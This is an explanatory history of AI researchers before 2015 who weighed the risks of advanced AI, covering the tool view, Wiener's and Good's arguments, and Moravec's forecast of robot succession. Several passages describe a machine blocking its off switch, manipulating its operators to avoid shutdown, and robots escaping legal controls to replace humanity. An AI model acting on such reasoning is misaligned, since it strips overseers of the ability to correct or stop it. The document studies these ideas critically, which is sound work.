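# AI researchers who took the risks of advanced AI seriously before 2015

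## What was the tool view, and who departed from it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, and for most of the next six decades its researchers regarded their programs as tools. On this view, an AI system, however capable, only does what people direct it to do, so it is no danger in its own right. If it causes harm, its holders believed, the fault lies with whoever built it badly or misused it. A minority of established researchers rejected the tool view before 2015. Some expected machines to outgrow human control and looked forward to it. Others thought the result could be a catastrophe, and a few tried to work out mathematically how this might happen.

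The fullest statements of the tool view date from late 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned the public about AI and researchers felt obliged to answer. Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, answered in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on Robohub. Brooks wrote that deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, could teach a machine to tell whether a picture showed a cat but did nothing to give it intent or an overarching goal. He argued that a malevolent machine would need intent, a deep understanding of people, and hands or other tools good enough to beat theirs, and that each of these was a harder problem than any the field had solved.

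Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy." He wrote that this fear assumes a clever enough program will start to set its own goals, even though a calculator has never started making its own calculations. He also warned, in a passage that appears in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that needless alarm could hold back advances that would save lives. Daniela Rus, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, was still telling audiences that "AI is just a tool" in *Remarks on AI* (2017).

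### Three claims in one

People who described AI as a tool usually meant that programs have no aims of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that human-level AI (AI about as good as people across most intellectual work) is too distant to matter. These claims support one another, but any one of them could be false while the others are true.

The claim about aims was hard to fault as a description of the systems of 2014. Etzioni remarked that IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was not eager to try another show. But a machine that never invents a purpose may still persistently pursue one that somebody gave it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made that the basis of a 2008 conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous even though its goal came entirely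 from its designers. Etzioni's calculator example does not refute this argument, because Omohundro never supposed that the machine would make up its own goals.

The off-switch claim often went unstated, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention. In *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency AFP, Ingham and Mollard (2014) quoted Allan Tucker of Brunel University, who called Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots "incredible tools" but said a human was still there directing them. Doubting that humans will always direct machines doesn't require believing that machines have aims. In The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right*, an academic pointed to power grid shutdowns caused by computer error, and imagined systems so fast, with components so small, that people would find them hard to turn off even though no machine had consciously taken control.

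Researchers were most confident that advanced AI was far off. Tony Cohn, a professor at Leeds, told Ingham and Mollard that full AI would certainly not come in his lifetime. Etzioni thought its arrival within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid strike that annihilates humanity, and Brooks thought machines with intentions of their own were most likely centuries away. The field had reason to be cautious. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, found that hopes peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they were embarrassed that such forecasts had failed.

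But a record of bad forecasts does not favour late dates over early ones. Brooks himself cited a study of 95 predictions in which experts had done no better than amateurs, and concluded that everyone is guessing. If so, "centuries" is also a guess. David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, agreed that no one can say when human-level AI will arrive but drew the opposite practical conclusion, writing that it therefore seemed prudent to think about its safety now.

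Alexander Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI*, a set of e-mail interviews from 2011 and 2012, shows that researchers could reject one of the three claims and still hold another. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's founding researchers, took human-level AI to mean machines that do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. He gave a 50% chance of that by 2050, and a 90% chance that such a machine could then improve itself to far beyond human skill within five years. Yet he put the probability that badly made AI would cause human extinction during this century at 0.01%. These estimates are consistent if Nilsson expected very capable machines to go on doing the jobs that people set them, though some of Kruel's readers could not reconcile them. In that case, he had given up the claim about distance and kept something like the claim about aims. He still wanted work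 on safety to start at once and to grow as the machines came nearer. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina held the reverse position. He was surprised that people were not more concerned about such questions, but he was not worrying yet because the problems of AI looked so difficult.

People who held the tool view could still care about safety. Etzioni co-wrote a 1994 paper that became, according to a LessWrong thread about his essay, one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety. In 2008 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers. Its members doubted that there would be a large-scale loss of control or an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would rapidly leave human intelligence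 behind. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the members still saw value in more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems will do.

### Tools and agents

Most researchers who departed from the tool view described AI systems as agents, a word from the field's own vocabulary. Russell and Norvig (1995) organized *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, around the word from its first edition. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. The agents that matter here choose their actions to pursue a goal.

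The textbook's chapter *Intelligent Agents* uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The robot can detect which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. The designer needs a score to define good performance. If the score is the amount of dirt picked up in an eight-hour shift, the robot can get the highest score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back out. Awarding a point for each clean square at each moment works better.

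A utility function is a rule of this kind inside the agent. It gives each outcome a number, so that the agent can prefer higher numbers to lower ones. Since the robot rarely knows what an action will lead to, it needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

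Suppose the robot is on A, which is clean, and cannot see B. It assigns a probability of one in four to dirt on B. Cleaning a dirty B would add eight points over the rest of the shift, and the electricity for the trip would subtract one. The expected gain from going to B is 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 1 point. Staying gains nothing, so the robot goes. If the probability were one in ten, the expected gain would be 0.1 × 8 − 1 = −0.2 points, and the robot would stay.

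In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies these probabilities or works out the best moves in advance. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The chapter adds that the standard for measuring any learning agent's performance should lie outside the agent, which must not be able to alter it to suit its own behaviour, a condition that is easy to meet when the robot has only two squares and one brush.

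People ask whether a tool works, who is using it and what for. An agent's designer sets a score and leaves the choice of actions to the system, so people also need to ask whether the score captures what the designer wanted, which unforeseen actions would raise it, and what happens if the system's actions can affect the score itself or the off switch. A robot vacuum cleaner earns no more points for cleaning once someone switches it off. If its model of the world included the switch, and it could block the switch, the same calculation that sent it to square B could favour blocking. The calculation requires neither malice nor consciousness, which is why Omohundro could make the case with a chess robot.

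Brooks was right that real vacuum cleaners were nowhere near this in 2014. He wrote that the Roomba does not distinguish people from other obstacles and does not know that houses exist. A machine with no representation of its switch has no way to act on it. The textbook treats "agent" as a way of analysing systems, not of dividing the world into two sorts of thing. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone enters 2 + 2, but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Etzioni used the same example, and both sides agreed about calculators. They disagreed about whether far more capable machines would still be like calculators in the respect that mattered. Familiarity with agents did not settle the question either. Michael Littman of Brown University, a specialist in reinforcement learning, responded to headlines about an open letter on AI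 by calling the machine takeover a science-fiction trope that would likely never arrive (Littman 2015).

### Who counts as mainstream

This report counts someone as a mainstream researcher if they have held a research post at a university or in industry, have published in the field, and are respected by colleagues. The blogger Scott Alexander used a similar but stricter test for his 2015 list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Our test considers a person's whole career, so it includes Omohundro, who had left his professorship by the time he gave his chess-robot talk, and Shane Legg, who wrote his main work on AI risk as a doctoral student, two years before he co-founded DeepMind.

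This history includes philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, independent writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and entrepreneurs such as Musk only where a researcher answered them or took up their ideas. They mattered a great deal to the public debate, but a common reply to them was that real experts did not share their worries, and testing that reply requires looking at the experts. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, recalled in the slides for *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist. Some AI researchers nevertheless drew on work from outside the field. Omohundro cited Yudkowsky, and Stuart Russell cited both Omohundro and Bostrom.

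| Researcher | Post | Years | Main work on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Carnegie Mellon University, Robotics Institute | 1988–1999 | *Mind Children*; *Robot* |
| Marcus Hutter | Dalle Molle Institute, Switzerland; later Australian National University | 2000–2012 | AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent; *Can Intelligence Explode?* |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Dalle Molle Institute and University of Lugano | 2003–2012 | The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself |
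| Steve Omohundro | Formerly University of Illinois; then Self-Aware Systems | 2007–2014 | *The Basic AI Drives* |
| Shane Legg | Dalle Molle Institute; later DeepMind | 2008–2014 | *Machine Superintelligence* |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | 2009–2014 | Group on long-term control, AAAI panel; essays on safe AI |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | 1995–2015 | The standard textbook; essays on machines with the wrong objective |
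| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | to January 2015 | Talk to the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI |

These people agreed on little except that machines might one day surpass humans. Moravec welcomed succession, the replacement of humanity by its machines as the leading form of intelligence, and described robots as our evolutionary heirs. Sutton came close to this view. He expected conventional humans to become less important whatever anyone did, and warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". But he also wanted legal and political arrangements to make the change go well.

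Others called for researchers to slow or abandon some lines of work. Few AI researchers supported this, and its best-known advocate, Bill Joy, was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Far more came to treat safety as a technical problem. Omohundro wanted a science of designing utility functions. Russell compared the task to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as a central part of their job. McAllester hoped to experiment on early systems while they were still too weak to do harm.

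Researchers who forecast powerful AI did not necessarily fear it. Moravec expected machines to overtake people by 2050 and was cheerful about the prospect. Nilsson expected something similar and thought extinction very unlikely. A researcher could also see danger in AI without forecasting that it would become powerful. Peter Bentley of University College London told Kruel that the field was not even on track to build something as clever as a frog. The only danger he could see was from stupid AI that worked so badly it killed people by accident.

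## What had the founders of computing and AI already warned of?

The warnings Selman's panel heard came from outside the field, but the first ones had come half a century earlier from people who helped found computing and AI. Most of them made the point in a few sentences and went back to other work, but Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good set out arguments detailed enough to check.

### Turing's two talks

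Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computing theory in the 1930s, spoke about the danger twice in 1951. In a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he considered what would happen if thinking machines were possible. He predicted that intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* misattributes this passage to "Can Digital Machines Think?", apparently meaning Turing's radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?". The timeline by lukeprog (2012), the username of Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* correctly attributes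 it to the lecture.

Turing gave a different warning in the radio talk, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). He imagined that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that humans, as a species, would still feel greatly humbled. He did not explain how machines that people could switch off would take control.

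### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the common assumption that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, so people can always step in and change its course.

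Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move with fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility. A learning program stops playing from time to time, reviews past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs beat the people who had written them. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known one, reported that it needed only 8 or 10 hours, starting from the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights nobody knew.

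Wiener granted that people can in principle stop any machine, but they have to know when to stop it, and a fast machine may finish before they understand what it is doing. He compared its operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because they send back no signal of their position. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine for fighting a push-button war would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that they have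 given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." Stuart Russell later used this sentence as a statement of the whole problem.

Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, barring malfunctions, puts out only what was put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

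He held to this even for much stronger machines. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature, Burck (1964) reported that Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines. But Samuel thought a person would first have to show them how, which would take more understanding than the machine had, so people would stay on top. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought anyone's chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But his own figures of ten billion cells and 100 connections per cell give a total of $10.5 billion. The total reaches a quintillion only if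 every cell connects to every other.

Much of Samuel's reply is true of a program that learns, but it doesn't refute Wiener's argument. The checkers program had no will, but neither does the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing exactly what he set it to do. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not gone in is harder to apply. He wrote the learning rule, and everything the program did followed from that rule and the games it played. But he did not put in the final weights, because he did not know them. He therefore could not predict the program's behaviour, even though he was its source, and an owner needs to predict a machine's behaviour to intervene in time. Samuel concedes even more in his remark about subsidiary intentions. If a machine derives intermediate aims from its main one, some of them may be aims the programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of them.

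Samuel's claim that the instructor must understand more than the machine was also hard to reconcile with his own defeats at checkers. He attributed these to the computer's memory, accuracy and speed, not to any knowledge beyond a human's reach. Wiener could accept that explanation, since he had argued that machines could escape human control without surpassing human intelligence.

Wiener overreached in places. He wrote that programs which beat their authors had escaped from completely effective control, but someone who loses to a checkers program can still turn it off. His bottle factory would fail only if nobody checked the warehouse for months. He also argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, citing clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. Those slaves had wishes of their own, so Samuel's denial that machines have a will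 is a fair answer to that comparison, though not to Wiener's argument about purposes.

Wiener had once been much calmer. In a 1952 essay, he wrote that the dangers of machines were those of human stupidity in material form, not of "an independent will". Commenting on that essay in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later views "an almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears largely unjustified. This was a reasonable verdict on the computers built by 1981. Yet Samuel also observed that Wiener had been calm partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, and that their speed and complexity had since grown in ways Wiener could not have foreseen.

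### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, a statistician, had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. John von Neumann, another founder of computing, came close to Good's main idea in lectures in 1949. As lukeprog notes, von Neumann thought that above a critical size, machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive. Good described such an explosion in 1959 and gave the argument its best-known form in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

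1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

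The third step follows fairly directly from the definition. If people designed the machine and it is far better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless that work is already close to some limit. The fourth step also assumes that the gains don't shrink too quickly. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total never reaches 120. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last (10, 11, 12.1), the total has no ceiling. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises don't rule out the first pattern.

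Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the fifth step often leave out its condition. The condition demands more than obedience, because Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it. They would have to trust that advice before they had any control over the machine.

Good still wanted someone to build the machine soon. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on its early construction, which Barrat connects with Good's fears about war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. Good also kept revising his estimates of when it would be built, which Muehlhauser collected. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

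In the 1970 paper he also explained how Turing's off switch could fail. The machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. In this scenario the machine needs no physical force, at least at the start, as long as people keep taking its advice. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

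### Fredkin, Minsky and Solomonoff

Ed Fredkin of MIT told Pamela McCorduck, for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), that machines would eventually have goals of their own, and that it would be very hard to keep one as a slave if it were a million times smarter than its owner. This resembles Wiener's point about slavery, except that Fredkin expected the machines to have independent goals.

Marvin Minsky warned about advanced AI in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, dated 1983 and published in 1984. He argued that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and that stating our wishes better would not prevent this because our goals are themselves ambiguous. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful, which people would be tempted to build partly to save the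 effort of working out what they wanted. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes his warning that even a slight accident of careless design could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours, perhaps with the well-meaning aim of protecting us from ourselves.

Minsky's former student Eric Drexler recalled that Minsky also said, in about 1990, that an infant learns language as a step towards getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might likewise turn the resources of the universe into computers. Omohundro made a similar argument with his chess robot in 2008. But Drexler published his recollection only in 2015, so it is weaker evidence than the afterword of what Minsky thought at the time.

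Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory (the study of the shortest programs that can produce given data), estimated in 1985 that once someone had built one machine at human level, it should not take much more than ten years to make ten thousand duplicates. Together they would have nearly the computing capability of the whole computer science community, even if no single machine was superhuman.

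Going from one machine to ten thousand in ten years takes a little over 13 doublings, or one about every nine months. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as much after ten years. The remaining factor of about 300 would have to come from higher spending or more efficient designs. That is a lot, but a machine that could do a researcher's work would attract a lot of money. Solomonoff was concerned about how fast change would then come. He listed inventions and discoveries from the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and computers, and asked his readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

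### Why no research programme followed

Good had hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards, and he called for an association to do it. No organization took up the task until the 1990s at the earliest.

The early AI researchers made the most optimistic forecasts, but they did no more about safety than the cautious generation that followed. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In the earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% within 20 to 50 years. A belief that human-level AI was too far off could explain why researchers did so little about safety after 1973, once the early forecasts had failed, but not before. Perhaps some of the early researchers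 were privately less confident. John Kelly and Oliver Selfridge, whom Burck quotes, compared AI researchers to pioneers who had so far tested their axes only on twigs.

Another possibility is that researchers kept quiet to protect their funding and reputations. In the early 1970s the US defence research agency cut its spending on AI, and the British government ended support for it at all but two universities. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, and so of "crackpottery". In 1970 *Life* magazine had quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which he vehemently denied having said. A researcher who had watched all this might well avoid talking about machines taking over. But this is only circumstantial evidence that anyone stayed silent for that reason. Nils Nilsson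 also remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years, and no safety programme began then either.

Some researchers thought there was nothing to study. *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (Samuel, 1962) began by stating that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Others worried about a nearer danger. Writing in *Science* a few years after Wiener, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned that people would hand moral and military decisions to computers too crude to make them. They proposed keeping people involved in the decisions, which required no theory of an intelligent machine's goals.

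The lack of a well-defined technical problem probably explains more than the other accounts, since it applies both before and after 1973. In the early 1960s Minsky divided AI into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. A student could write a program in any of these areas and see whether it worked. In 1960 Wiener told people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, but he gave no method for checking it. In 1982 Good proposed giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, from which it would form a general theory of ethics, but no machine of the time could have begun to do this. Some of the mathematics did exist. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had formalized expected utility in the 1940s, and Wiener discussed their theory of games in the same 1960 article. But researchers had no program capable enough for a badly chosen goal to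 cause trouble they could study. Samuel's checkers program didn't help, because everyone already agreed on what counted as winning.

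## Why did Hans Moravec expect robots to replace humanity, and welcome it?

Hans Moravec's programs were also far too weak for a badly chosen goal to cause trouble. He arrived at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971 and worked on getting a computer to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The computer needed several minutes to process each picture. According to *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders* (Holt, 1998), by the end of the decade the robot could cross about fifteen metres of open ground before it got confused and stopped. Moravec received his doctorate for this work in 1980, then moved to Carnegie Mellon University and ran its Mobile Robot Laboratory. He wanted to know why seeing was so hard for a machine. His answer led him to predict that robots would replace humanity, which he thought people should welcome.

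### How far computers had to go

John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory, believed that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec recalls their disagreement in the preface to his second book, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). He thought the machines were simply too slow. In an essay that he began in 1976, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he estimated how much too slow:

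1. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the eye in effect sends the brain a picture of a million points.
2. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges. It can therefore perform about 1,000 operations on each picture.
3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.
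4. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation on a million-point picture.

The computer was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec then divided that figure by about ten, because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

He checked the result with a formula from information theory. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in time t, its computing power is log₂N / t, in bits per second. Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which can switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. This gives 40 trillion bits per second, compared with about 8.5 million for the PDP-10. The ratio is nearly five million, though he called it about a million. The check is weaker than it looks because the formula measures how unpredictable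 a system is, not whether it does anything useful. Forty billion coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would score as high as the brain. The estimate from vision at least compares a brain and a computer doing the same job.

Moravec expected the gap to close within ten years. The price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years, and he thought computing would get cheaper faster than that, 100-fold over the next five years and another tenfold over the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. He expected it to buy the equivalent of a million by the late 1980s.

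*After Life* (Moravec, 1989) estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion instructions per second, ten thousand times the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer. Moravec based this figure on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina delivers about a million results ten times a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he scaled by volume alone, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He expected cheap machines to reach that speed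 in the 2020s.

Moravec's target date had moved from about 1988 to about 2038. Part of the delay arose because he first had a million-dollar installation in mind and later a thousand-dollar computer. He estimated that the price of computing power fell a thousandfold every twenty years, so this change accounts for twenty of the fifty years.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, in the discussion that opens with Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually specialized tissue. From the number of signals passing between groups of neurons, he got a figure 100 times higher than Moravec's. Even if Sandberg was right, the date would hardly have changed, because Moravec thought computer power was doubling every year, which would make up a factor of 100 in less than seven years.

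Hanson doubted that slow computers were holding AI back. Progress had followed computer speed in chess and image analysis, but many researchers had avoided those problems because of the processing required. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs failed for lack of knowledge. Moravec replied that the computers available to most AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, partly because people like McCarthy thought that was fast enough. He admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight.

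### From lizard to human

Faster computers would still need software, and Moravec thought AI researchers had made a mistake by starting with chess and logic, which people do badly and learned only recently. Seeing and moving are much harder, but they seem easy because hundreds of millions of years of evolution made our ancestors good at them. He wanted to develop robots in the same order as evolution. His first book, *Mind Children* (1988), described robots that would gain one animal ability after another, and *Robot* (1999) turned this into a schedule of four generations, each lasting about a decade. The figures for computing power come from his 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*.

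| Generation | Decade | Power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Moves around and handles objects under a fixed program |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 million | Human | Reasons about what it simulates |

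In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he explained the differences between the generations of robots with the example of a robot that cooks beef Stroganoff and keeps banging its elbow on a cabinet. A first-generation robot would go on banging it until its owner moved the work or got new software. A second-generation robot would learn by a form of reinforcement learning, in which a "pain" signal after each collision made it less likely to repeat its recent choices, so it would gradually switch to the other arm. A third-generation robot would make its mistakes in simulation before it started cooking. A fourth-generation robot would take a general instruction such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot" and work out the steps itself.

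In *After Life*, Moravec wrote that a robot's pain and pleasure signals, if badly adjusted, might build up into a crippling phobia or addiction. But he treated this as an engineering fault that would spoil the robot's work, not as a reason to doubt that people could control a much more capable machine.

### Competition and ownership

Moravec had already made the displacement argument in his 1978 essay, and it does not require machines to be cleverer than people. Machines that were only as clever would still be cheaper to make and maintain, would not tire, and could work on the sea floor or in space, where keeping people alive is expensive. They could also design better versions of themselves, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Moravec did not think making them benevolent would help: "Regardless of how benevolent these machines are made, homo sapiens will simply be outclassed."

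Moravec believed that competition between societies would lead robots to replace humanity. Sending probes to Jupiter and Mars had cost much less than sending people to the Moon, and he expected that factories and settlements would also cost much less with machines than with people. A community with more machines per person would therefore expand faster, and its human members would become a "parasitic drag" on its growth. Over time, the faster communities would make up nearly all the intelligent activity in the solar system, and the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

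But a ratio can approach zero without anyone disappearing. Suppose a human settlement doubles in size every twenty years and a machine settlement every five, starting from equal sizes. After a century, the machine settlement has grown about a million-fold and humans make up about 0.003% of the total, but there are 32 times as many of them as before. For people to lose what they have, the machines must also want it and be able to take it.

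Moravec needed a reason why robots would stop being property, because a low ratio of people to machines doesn't put the machines in charge. A farmer with ten tractors may drive neighbours with a hundred labourers out of business, but the farmer still owns the tractors. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that as robots made more decisions for themselves, they would slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own." He did not say why, and Samuel's checkers program had made many decisions without developing a purpose of its own.

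In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to displace workers and make their owners rich. The majority would then vote for a share of the wealth. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension by gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. "We will retire the entire human race," he told an interviewer (Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*). Robots would not get the vote. Engineers would build corporate law into the companies' software, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, and law-abiding companies would act together against any that went rogue. Moravec thought such machines could be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

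By 1994 Moravec expected people to keep the Earth, and he wanted to ban anyone who became a robot from living on it. He expected human control to lapse in space. Taxes and the need for huge experiments would push companies out into the solar system, where some would outlive their parent firms on Earth. These survivors would have no customers and pay no taxes, so their built-in laws would seldom apply, and they would rewrite themselves as they pleased. Any that fell behind, along with people who had become robots, would risk being "eaten" by their neighbours for materials.

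This makes the outcome much less inevitable than the earlier argument implied. If people can build companies that enjoy obeying the law and police one another, they can also require the laws to stay in force after a parent firm goes bankrupt, or forbid companies to send out machines that nobody can reach. Moravec's forecast requires controls that keep the Earth safe for generations but then fail a little farther out in space. Rivalry between governments might cause that failure, since a country that relaxed its rules could grow faster than one that kept them. But governments sometimes agree to restrain one another, and Moravec gives no reason why they could not do so here.

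Moravec may also have been too confident about the controls. He acknowledged that robot companies would sometimes interpret their laws creatively, but thought a period of tuning would restore the intended meaning. Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that pursue an imitation of the purpose people intended. Moravec's companies would do this while being far more intelligent than the people trying to tune them.

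### Children of the mind

Moravec welcomed the replacement of humanity by robots because he saw them as its descendants, which he thought other people had failed to recognize. Humans pass on both DNA and culture, and he believed culture already held much more information. Robots that had grown up among people and learned their skills and values would carry on that culture. He was not complaining when he described humanity in *Mind Children* as "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*).

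In the 1978 essay he had given other reasons. He argued that everyone dies anyway and lives on only through children and culture. The machines could keep a record of human minds and genes, and could bring back a whole human community if there was ever a reason to. He thought that trying to hold them back would be "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", since sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or an invasion would come that only a more capable civilization could handle.

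For anyone who found being replaced by robots too impersonal, Moravec described an operation. A surgeon, probably a robot, opens your skull while you are awake and studies a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that imitates them and connects the program to the surrounding brain. You have a button that switches between the neurons and the program. If you can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump, until your whole mind is running on a computer. You can then think a thousand times faster, make backup copies of yourself and travel to the Moon by radio.

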